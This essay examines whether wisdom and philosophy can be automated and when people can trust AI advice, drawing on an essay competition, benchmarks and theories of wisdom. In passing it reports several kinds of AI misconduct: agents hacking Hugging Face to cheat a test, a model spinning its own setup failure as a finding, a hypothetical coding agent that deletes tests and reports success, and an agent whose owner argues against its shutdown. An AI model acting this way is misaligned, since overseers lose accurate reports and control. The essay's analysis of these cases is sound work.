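# Can wisdom and philosophy be automated, and when should automated advice be trusted?

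## The question and the argument behind it

Automating wisdom and philosophy means using artificial intelligence for two kinds of thinking that people have so far done themselves. Wisdom here means avoiding large mistakes in a plan, and philosophy means trying to answer questions that observation can't settle. The subject is young, and it draws on computer science, philosophy and the psychology of advice. It matters in practice because so many people already take their questions to AI systems. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

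### A decision without precedent

Delaware may soon provide a hard case. In January 2027 its legislature returns to a draft bill that would allow companies run entirely by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. According to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), by the law firm Fasken, such a company could sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. A committee of state officials would decide which companies could join a 30-month trial. The law would be the first of its kind in the United States, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

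Suppose the bill passes, and one official on that committee has two weeks to rule on a company whose agent has acted outside its permitted limits. She plans to suspend the agent. One of the owner's objections is new to her: the agent has interests of its own, which the law must weigh before anyone switches it off. As evidence, the owner cites the agent's novel design, its long memories and its expressed wish to go on running.

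Precedent is of little help to her. Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who hold rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as corporations, which hold some of the same rights because this makes commerce run more smoothly. Juristic personhood is an old idea. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) mentions a commentary of 1250 in which Pope Innocent IV explained how a monastery could have rights without having a soul. Delaware's bill would create something like a juristic person, but the owner's objection is about natural personhood, for which the nearest comparisons are with human beings.

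Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that already prohibit AI personhood, and legislators elsewhere want to follow. The sponsor of one such bill thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). A Missouri bill would declare AI nonsentient, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). A legislature can decide by vote who pays for an accident, but it can't settle whether a system has experiences that way.

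Scholars would give the official conflicting advice. Hoel and Aguirre think that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if some future systems counted as natural persons, American law would still permit a mandatory off-switch, provided that the switch suspended the system reversibly and kept its stored state.

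So she asks an AI assistant. Within seconds it returns several well-organized paragraphs, which conclude that the agent has no interests the law needs to consider. The answer may be correct, but she has nothing to check it against, and it contains no sign of doubt.

An answer of this kind seems to make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI advice was wrong, so the results don't measure how often such advice is wrong. Participants with AI advice almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for error restored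 some of their caution, but far from all. These results suggest that the official should not count on her own hesitation to protect her.

### What kind of adviser she has

The assistant is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Developers train it to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of writing. After each miss, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or another program scores the attempt, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

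An output is easy to score when there is ground truth, a known correct answer to check it against. Sums can be checked this way, and software can be tested. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins. No rule determines whether an AI agent has interests. A human grader can still reward answers to that question for being clear, careful or agreeable, but the model will then learn to produce answers with those qualities, whether or not they are correct.

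Her case is also out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the cases the model learned from. The training text will have included plenty about corporations, animals and fictional robots, but nothing about this agent. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for decision-making, reports that as of January 2026 language models easily supplied the standard advice for standard situations, but did worse the more a situation depended on its particular details. Models have improved since. The official would still have difficulty telling an answer borrowed from other cases from a well-reasoned one, because the two can read exactly alike.

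### The argument in five steps

Why treat this as a problem for the world and not only for one official? An influential answer comes from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the announcement of a contest that he organised in April 2024 with AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI. His reasoning takes up a few sentences there. Set out in steps, it runs:

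1. AI will probably automate more and more categories of thinking.
2. By default, the direction of the world follows from the choices people make, and the best thinking available to them informs those choices.
3. People choose better and more wisely when they understand the issues and have deep, wise thinking to advise them.
4. Advanced AI will reshape the world and create many new situations in which a great deal may hang on a decision.
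5. So the wisdom of people's decisions will at some point depend, probably crucially, on how advanced, reliable and widespread automated good thinking about new situations is.

Much of this argument is empirical. Events will show whether machines take over more kinds of thinking and whether they bring about unfamiliar situations. The claim that choices steer the world is also empirical, but it depends heavily on the qualifier "by default", because competition or accident can take a society somewhere nobody chose. As AI systems make more decisions by themselves, human choices also explain less of what happens.

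The claim about advice is partly conceptual. If "wise thinking" means whatever thinking leads to good choices, then wise advice helps by definition and no experiment could test the claim. To make it testable, a researcher has to define what counts as a better choice beforehand, then compare people who had the adviser with people who did not. That is feasible for a medical diagnosis or a sales forecast, but much harder for the official's ruling, because people who disagree about machine consciousness will also disagree about which ruling was better.

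The conclusion also depends on unaided human thinking falling behind, a step that Cotton-Barratt covers only quickly. He grants that the outcome will depend to some extent on how much good human thinking goes into the new questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, gives a reason to expect too little: people and institutions may not respond any faster when AI progress speeds up. Policymakers already face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

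The five steps don't imply that automated advice will be good. The premises also fit a fluent adviser that everybody uses but that fails on new cases and makes decisions worse. The conclusion therefore mentions reliability and reach as well as ability. The official's assistant might produce an excellent analysis on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday, or an excellent system might exist that her office has never bought. Even if she had an excellent and reliable system, she would need grounds for believing it. Cotton-Barratt asked the entrants, as an open question, what proofs, audits or track record would enable decision-makers and voters to trust such advice correctly.

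He offered all this as starting points he was not sure of. The contest drew 90 entries, and the judges' comments in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* show that they thought the field had far to go. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, saw a large gap between existing work and what seems possible. Bradford Saad, a philosopher then at Oxford, became more convinced that big theoretical insights into automating philosophy would be extremely hard to get, but more hopeful about narrower projects, such as testing philosophical reasoning in existing systems.

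### Wisdom, philosophy and four dangers

Cotton-Barratt defines wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". This is a working definition, and some rival definitions put intuition or character first. He describes an unwise planner as one who takes clever steps, each following well from the last, but loses sight of the purpose along the way and ends up defeating the original goal. Wisdom in his sense also includes noticing a bad assumption in an old ontology, the set of categories people use to describe a situation. For example, the legal category of a natural person assumes a single continuing individual, but Hoel and Aguirre point out that frontier AI systems are more like swarms. An adviser that asked only whether "the agent" has interests might overlook the question of how many agents there are.

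Cotton-Barratt defines philosophy as the attempt to find answers "by thinking things through, without the ability to observe answers", which he considers close to what the academic discipline does. He leaves open whether automating wisdom and automating philosophy are one topic or two. The official's case shows how they can differ. Whether the agent has interests is a philosophical question, and she is unlikely to settle it in two weeks. A wise adviser might tell her that she does not have to. If Alexander and Simon are right about the law, she can suspend the agent, preserve its stored state and avoid the worst mistake on either view. The confident paragraphs on her screen answer the philosophical question but leave out this option.

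Cotton-Barratt names four dangers that progress in automating wisdom and philosophy might reduce. One is that people act unwisely, in predictable ways that they later regret. For example, Delaware's committee might admit a company with too little capital to cover the harm it does, and local taxpayers might then pay for the rest. Fasken reports that the bill's critics fear this. Trusted advice could make such errors less common, particularly where people have no experience to draw on.

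People also make philosophical errors, and his example is the consciousness and rights of AI. A state might deny all protection to systems that can suffer, or give lasting powers to systems that feel nothing.

AI systems can act unwisely too. Cotton-Barratt imagines one that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, regrets it. A milder case occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in what WHYY describes as an effort to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company, but doing so defeated the purpose of the test.

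The last danger is that AI systems could make philosophical errors, which would matter most if very capable systems were in effect running the world. The example is acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents that can never communicate or affect one another. Each agent does its part because it predicts that the other, reasoning similarly, will do the same. Philosophers dispute whether this makes sense. A powerful system that wrongly engaged in acausal trade, or wrongly refused to, could make a very large mistake that no experiment would reveal.

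### Advising and deciding

These dangers differ in who makes the decision. An adviser supplies reasons, options or a recommendation, and a person then chooses and answers for the choice. A decision-making system acts without waiting for a person's judgement. The official's assistant is an adviser, whereas the agent that runs the Delaware company makes decisions. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. If the official signs whatever the assistant recommends, the assistant has in effect made the ruling, even though she is still formally the decision-maker.

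*Design Sketches* favours the advisory role. It describes a good system as a "deep briefing" that maps who is affected, compares the main options and marks which points are uncertain, so that people stay informed and do not hand over their decisions entirely. David Manley, a philosopher and another of the competition's judges, drew a related distinction between two aims after reading the entries. The first is to improve human thinking, which a system can do without being wise, for example by mapping which objections in a philosophical debate nobody has answered. The second is to have AI systems reach philosophical conclusions on people's behalf. Manley became more optimistic that the second aim can be achieved, but more hesitant about whether anyone should want it. He would want to inspect such a system's whole chain of reasoning before trusting its hunches, and he noted that the more open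 the reasoning is to inspection, the more it also improves human thinking.

### Which abilities arrive first

Cotton-Barratt partly accepts the objection that better automated thinking is simply more powerful AI, and that powerful AI is the source of the trouble. He agrees that wisdom and philosophy are capabilities, and that doing them well probably requires systems well beyond those of 2024. But a system's wisdom might keep pace with its general ability or lag behind it, and he worries that smart action could be automated faster than wise action.

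His reply rests on the idea of differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 in *Existential Risks*. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that bans on commercially attractive technologies could fully work, but he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear developed early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

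Cotton-Barratt returned to this subject with Lizka Vaintrob in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which lists "AI for philosophy" among the applications worth speeding up. They expect the market to deliver most valuable applications before long, so deliberate effort may bring them forward by a few weeks or months, and perhaps by years for tools with little commercial appeal. When AI is advancing quickly, even a short speedup could mean that a protective ability arrives before the danger it addresses. Their suggested methods include collecting datasets of known mistakes and building ways to grade performance automatically. The companion *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that speeding up a good tool is easier than holding back a bad one, because anyone can start without first building a consensus. It also acknowledges that if a tool speeds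 up AI as a whole, some people will rightly see that as a downside.

Wisdom and philosophy are hard to grade, whereas abilities with ground truth improve quickly under automatic scoring. By default, those abilities may well improve first, which is the order Cotton-Barratt fears. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises a similar worry about safety research, which may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because safety is harder to measure.

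Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that protective technologies can be told apart from dangerous ones clearly enough to guide funding. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one has less reason to fear retaliation and may be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker if one side withholds it from the other. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance and superintelligence, which many people would now say increase risk.

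Automated wisdom is open to the same doubt. An adviser that helps people avoid large errors will also help a would-be tyrant avoid them, and *Design Sketches* admits that people can make decisions that they fully endorse but that are bad for the world. In the competition, Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed training language models in what they called cross-context deduction, which they considered necessary for good philosophy. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, enjoyed the paper but guessed that success would do more harm than good, because the gain to philosophy would not justify the advance in dangerous capabilities. Nielsen recommends continually re-evaluating whether a line of work reduces risk, and getting independent judgements from people with different views.

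## Why more kinds of thinking are expected to be automated

Cotton-Barratt's argument starts from the premise that AI will probably automate more and more kinds of thinking. In law, for example, people who accept this premise may mean that a machine can produce a good legal analysis at least sometimes, that it can do so reliably, or that people will want its analysis in place of a lawyer's. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

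### Three arguments for more automation

The most familiar argument is that machines have taken over one kind of thinking after another, including some that experts thought were safe from automation, and that the remaining kinds aren't different in any important way, so the trend should continue. Twenty years ago, many economists expected machines to take over only routine tasks, whose rules people can write down. Medical diagnosis seemed safe because doctors can't fully explain their own judgement. Programs later matched doctors at many diagnoses by comparing each new case with thousands of old ones instead of following written rules.

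A critic can accept this history and still think the remaining categories differ because their answers are harder to check. Chess games have winners, software passes or fails its tests, and a biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right. If machines succeeded because they could learn from such answers, the trend is weak evidence about the Delaware official's question. The categories are also loosely defined. A program that labels scans has automated diagnosis in one sense, but doctors still decide whom to scan.

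Another argument, which doesn't depend on history, starts from the fact that brains are physical systems and do every kind of thinking that people do. If a computer can reproduce whatever in a brain's workings matters for thought, it can in principle think about anything a person can. The physicist Roger Penrose denied that a computer can do this, arguing in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians grasp truths by means no program could copy. His view is harder to hold now that programs solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

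The better objection is that little follows from the argument, even if it is correct. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that a thinking machine can use that little power, yet nobody knows how to build one. The argument includes no dates or costs, and it provides no reason to think that language models are the right design. It also applies only to what humans can do. Where people have never agreed on answers, as in much of philosophy, the existence of brains shows only that a machine could take part in the debate.

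The argument from transfer assumes that training today's models on checkable problems teaches them general habits, such as splitting a problem into parts or going back after a mistake, and that these habits also help with questions nobody can check. If so, progress in mathematics and coding would also improve thinking in other areas.

But the training may teach only the narrower skill of passing automatic checks. A model that has learned to keep trying until it passes a test has a poor method for questions that have no test. For example, the blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems and scores well with automatic graders, but often fails to work out what its user wanted. This assessment is based largely on users' impressions, and some of the users quoted in the post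 disagree with it.

### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence in 2026 that more kinds of thinking will be automated comes from mathematics. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with definite answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model has also helped to solve problems that had long been open. Open problems are a stricter test than any benchmark because their solutions could not have been in the training text.

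One of them was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that are built from polynomials and send a space to itself. According to the conjecture, any such map that passes a simple test, a calculation with its derivatives, can be reversed by another polynomial map. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. To check a counterexample, a mathematician only needs to do the calculation and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

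In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is infeasible. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

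These results show that machines can produce original thinking of the highest quality in at least one field. They are much weaker evidence that machines can do this reliably, because a published proof doesn't include the failed attempts before it. In mathematics these failures hardly matter, because checking removes them.

### Judgement about experiments

Most research can't be checked like a proof, and scientists have to judge which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of this skill on eight new AI research tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The tested model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second model wrote and ran the code so that coding skill would not distort the comparison. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human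 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. They counted only the best human attempt on each task.

The score is a ratio of computing time. Let *s* be the lower of the two final results, the model's and the expert's. Then:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach *s* ÷ model's hours to reach *s*

The run that finished at *s* counts as having used its whole budget. A model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result therefore scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier among leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, although thezvi warns that leaked material may have helped it.

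The acceleration is in how efficiently the AI systems use computing time. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final results, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months. They also had a model sort 540 of the systems' chosen submissions by novelty, and none had a component that was new to the published literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either: 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered a known part. The tasks seem to have rewarded skilful recombination, so they are weak evidence of whether AI systems or human experts could invent something if a problem required it.

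In a smaller experiment that bears on the argument from transfer, researchers withheld the scoring rule and the running scores on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had never faced the harder version, so the lower figures understate how the models compare with people. If skill without a visible score were growing much more slowly than skill with one, the newer model should have lost a larger share of its multiplier, but it lost a slightly smaller share. This is mild support for transfer to a setting where the models could still build their own tests, as they did in almost every run, whereas the Delaware official's assistant couldn't build a test for whether an agent has interests.

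### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own office work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, with full marks meaning that it could hand the task over. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

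The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup, and that suspicion is close to what Cotton-Barratt means by noticing a bad assumption.

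Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A gap of that size suggests that skill doesn't transfer evenly from benchmarks to office work.

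The sample is small, just a few tasks from one organisation, and the staff were judging possible replacements for themselves. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once machines master them will keep showing failure even as automation advances.

Other groups have found similar weaknesses. Researchers gave two agents six days and $3,000 each to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors reviewed the results and rejected both, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they struggled to recognise when a line of work had failed. In a much larger study, 936 agents each led a research project. Their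 papers scored higher than human ones on rigour, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*.

### Why checkable tasks come first

Ground truth allows automatic scoring during training, and it also helps when the trained model is used. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 99% at about 460 attempts. If any attempt succeeds, a perfect checker can find it and show the user a correct answer. Without a checker, the user gets 460 answers, of which about four or five are right, and can't tell which.

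Checkability doesn't fully explain which tasks AI can do, because a reliable check can help identify a good idea but can't produce one. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though such code can be tested, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper the models had not seen. The gains were easy to measure, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of them.

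A model may already reason well about machine consciousness some of the time, but neither its developers nor its users can tell when it does, so they can't train on those answers or rely on them. Slow progress on questions whose answers can't be checked is therefore not a sign that machines can't think about them.

The model also can't simply do the checking if it rates its own work above better work by people. In the study with two agents, the systems relied too heavily on the most lenient of their several review tools. Agreement among experts is another substitute. Anthropic describes a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. A model that disagrees with the experts gets the same score whether it is wrong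 or has identified something they missed.

### Reliable output and wanted output

A single good answer can make a system look more dependable than it is. According to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in one financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts at each question were independent, its average accuracy on a single attempt was between 62.5% and about 91%. It would be about 91% if every question was equally hard, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62, and 62.5% if the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong.

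Long assignments are harder still, because one missed detail can spoil the result. In June 2026, the best model on a test built from multi-week office projects met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Models have improved since then. On that test, weaker models missed files or returned unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by comparing several sources, and a reader is less likely to catch those mistakes.

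People might not want even a perfectly reliable machine. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for years, yet chess is more popular than ever, because spectators care about who is playing. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel sorrow. Other people object on moral grounds. They think a human ought to pass a prison sentence or decide on a risky operation, because somebody must answer for the decision. Delaware might keep a human official for that reason even if an AI system ruled just as well.

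Economists add that people could still have work even if machines did everything better. Machines would be most valuable in the tasks where their advantage was greatest, and it would be wasteful to leave people idle when they could do the rest. But that work might not pay enough to live on. The preference for human workers may also fade, since few patients would insist on a human doctor if the automated one were far more accurate. The moral objection to machines making decisions would last only among people who care who decides, however good the decision is.

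People may also want AI advice before it is reliable, since hundreds of millions already consult AI systems that still make such mistakes. Yet high ability doesn't guarantee demand. Every, a company with a team of 30, tries out new models on its daily work. According to thezvi, nobody there who tested GPT-6.2 Astra switched back to it.

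## What wisdom is and which parts a machine could have

The Delaware official's assistant never mentioned that she could suspend the agent reversibly. To build a wiser assistant, a developer needs some idea of what this one lacked. Cotton-Barratt defines wisdom as being "good at avoiding large-scale errors", which describes a result but not the thinking that produces it. Four other accounts are attempts to describe that thinking.

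A hypothetical case from *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) helps to compare them. A user asks a coding agent to clean up a repository, the collection of files in a software project. The agent deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation in its own style, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Each step makes the repository look tidier, but programmers relied on the tests to find faults, so the project is now less reliable and harder to repair.

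### Is wisdom just good thinking?

The agent was unwise by Cotton-Barratt's definition, because it forgot the purpose of the job and did serious damage. The definition was partly made for such cases and fits them well, but it works less well for people who are merely competent. Oscar Delaney, who entered Cotton-Barratt's competition with *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024), complains that the definition brings to mind generals and logistics experts, who reason methodically towards whatever objective they have chosen. He thinks avoiding large errors is central to any good reasoning, so the word "wisdom" adds little. If he is right, developers who want systems that are wise in this sense could simply wait for more intelligent ones.

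Chang thinks they would wait in vain. Intelligence is enough to pursue a goal, but judging first whether anyone should pursue it takes wisdom. The argument rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system can get better at pursuing a terrible goal without discovering that the goal is terrible.

The repository is a poor example of this, however, because there was nothing wrong with the user's goal, which was presumably to make the project easier to work on. The agent misunderstood that goal, and a more intelligent agent might not have. In another competition entry, *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis expects advanced AI systems to become wise in this sense without special effort, because a planner that ignores its own likely mistakes makes bad plans. But he agrees with Chang about bad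 goals. He argues that an AI system told to earn as much money as possible by any means necessary would carry out the order wisely, but wouldn't question it unless it was designed to. More intelligence may therefore help an AI system keep sight of its goal without correcting a bad one.

### Stored results and fresh search

Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize in the AI Impacts competition, connects wisdom with a distinction from the blog post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization*. Direct optimisation searches through the options on the spot, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. Amortised optimisation reuses the results of earlier search, distilled from many past cases into a rule, a habit or a trained network, so that each later use takes little effort. Laine calls people wise if they are good at using such stored results to produce new ones.

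This account works best for practices that succeed even though nobody knows why. In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant women from eating shark, which contains chemicals that raise the risk of birth defects. The connection is too weak and delayed for any one family to notice, so the taboo contains knowledge that no individual had.

Laine also explains why large plans depend on stored results. A planner with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion plans to compare. Go has even more possibilities, so AlphaGo used networks trained on many games to pick out a few moves worth examining. Governments planning a war need similar shortcuts, and they get many of them from history.

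In the repository, an agent that searches only for ways to make the files tidier will eventually arrive at deleting the tests. An agent that has absorbed programmers' rule against deleting tests will leave them alone, even if it can't explain the rule. But stored results can also cause the mistake, since deleting old files is often good practice and the agent may have been following that habit. Reusing past search is therefore not enough for wisdom. David Manley, one of the judges, points out that GPT-1, a primitive language model from 2018, was also made of amortised optimisation, and nobody would call it wise.

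### What happens when change speeds up

Old people were once the natural source of advice, but today parents ask their children how to use a phone. Laine built a simple model of this shift. Let *I* be the amount of fresh search that a civilisation does in a year, and let *A* be its stock of useful past results. Each past year contributes to the stock in proportion to how much search people did then, multiplied by the fraction of the results that are still relevant. The model tracks the ratio

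r = A ÷ I

which gives the size of the stock in years of current search. When r is high, looking for an existing answer tends to pay off. When r is low, thinking the problem through afresh becomes a better bet.

Suppose that search grows at a steady rate *g* and that old results lose relevance at a steady rate *d*. There was less search *s* years ago, by a factor of e^(−gs), and its results have since faded by a further factor of e^(−ds). Adding up all the past years gives

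r = 1 ÷ (g + d)

If the growth rate and *d*, the rate at which old lessons go out of date, are both 2% a year, r is 25. If AI raises the growth rate to 30%, r falls to about 3, because each year brings much more search than the last, which makes all past search smaller by comparison. Faster change may also raise *d*, and if it rose to 20%, r would fall to 2.

The ratio never reaches zero, because current search later becomes part of the stock. Laine tried several patterns of growth and decay, and in most of them r settled at a constant level. The stock keeps growing throughout and loses value only relative to new search.

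When growth is fast, though, most of the useful stock is recent. With both rates at 2%, about two thirds of it is more than ten years old. With growth at 30%, only about 4% is. People in that position would still look things up all the time, but they would have little use for what their grandparents knew. Laine adds that the model is less useful for the period just after a very sudden jump in AI ability, when there may be hardly any relevant results to look up.

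An individual, by contrast, can do only a tiny share of the world's thinking but has access to much of what others have recorded. The Delaware official can't reconstruct the law of persons in two weeks, so she has to rely on existing work even if her case is new.

*Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), written by the person who drew the original distinction, predicts that stored results will become more dominant as technology advances. It pictures a civilisation's answered questions as a sphere, with new search happening only at the surface. As the sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface. Whether this contradicts Laine depends on how fast the surface moves. If it moves outwards at a constant speed, the stock of old answers grows relative to each year's new ones. If its speed increases in proportion to the sphere's radius, the ratio stays constant, as in Laine's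 model. The post also treats knowledge as capital that needs upkeep, since links break, formats change and words shift in meaning. It describes its forecast as speculative.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

Ruthenis defines wisdom as a set of heuristics about heuristics. An ordinary heuristic, or rule of thumb, produces a plan or a belief. A wise one predicts what will really happen to somebody who relies on that rule of thumb. He writes this as

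(Y → X) → Y

Causes lead to effects, as when deleting files (X) makes a repository tidy (Y). Planning starts from the effect the planner wants and works back to an action that should bring it about (Y → X). In Ruthenis's formalism, wisdom takes this whole habit of planning as its input and predicts the Y it will lead to in practice. Ruthenis admits that parts of the formalism are shaky.

He illustrates this with a reader who has to get up early. At one in the morning she decides that another fifteen minutes with her book will make no difference. She is right, but she repeats the reasoning until 6:40. A week later she is reading at one in the morning again, and the argument seems just as sound. If she is wise, she remembers where it led and goes to bed. Similarly, a wise coding agent would ask what usually happens to a project when someone removes whatever looks untidy.

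To make such predictions, a person must know which past cases resemble the present one. The official could compare the owner's plea with other excuses from businesses facing a penalty, most of which deserve little weight. Or she could compare it with past occasions when people denied that some group's suffering mattered and were badly wrong. The two comparisons lead to different rulings, and Ruthenis has no rule for choosing between them. He acknowledges that people often overuse this kind of "outside view", and that a heuristic about heuristics may itself need checking. Manley considers it one of the things wise people characteristically do, rather than the whole of wisdom.

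### Intuition and metacognition

Delaney defines wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". He has in mind people such as experienced firefighters, who can sense that a building is dangerous before they can explain how they know. An experienced programmer might react the same way when the tests disappear. But some thinking that seems wise is slow and explicit. For example, a political consultant may imagine that his candidate has already lost and work out what could have caused the defeat. Intuition also comes from experience with similar cases, so it is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that worry Cotton-Barratt.

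The consultant example comes from *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), which brings together psychological research on wisdom. The paper defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning problems that calculation can't settle. A problem may be intractable because the values involved have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the situation is far outside past experience, or the calculation would take too long.

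People handle such problems with two types of strategy. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers. They include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones, which often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". People use metacognitive strategies to find the information that an object-level strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result is plausible.

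Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a world-class cardiologist who can't make sense of a patient's symptoms. She recognises the limits of her knowledge and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. Before accepting his view, she considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes the colleague's expertise less relevant. Delaney's definition fits this case badly, since the cardiologist's intuition had failed. In the repository, a plausibility check might have caught the mistake, because a project with no tests can't fail any, so a perfect record after a mass deletion should look suspicious.

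Ruthenis's reader is a harder case for this account. She knows when she has to get up and can count the hours, so her problem isn't intractable, yet she is still unwise. A跳skilled swindler is also a problem for the account, because he may be excellent at taking other people's perspectives, adapting to the context and recognising what he doesn't know, without being wise. Johnson and colleagues accept that metacognition isn't all of wisdom, and that most models of wisdom also include concern for others. They hope that the two will go together in machines, because people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative. But that is a correlation among humans, who need each other's goodwill, and it may not hold for machines that don't need it.

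### Wisdom that nobody can explain

Manley's main objection to Laine is that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise. In the best case, an arrow-maker knows that generations of trial and error lie behind his method and that he is unlikely to improve on it alone. In the worst case, people copy a harmful custom out of superstition. People reuse stored results in both cases, and Manley thinks the difference is deliberate reasoning about why the practice deserves trust. Someone who adopts a useful practice without such reasoning is, in his view, lucky and often very unwise. He adds that an idea can spread because it is catchy, without benefiting the people who adopt it.

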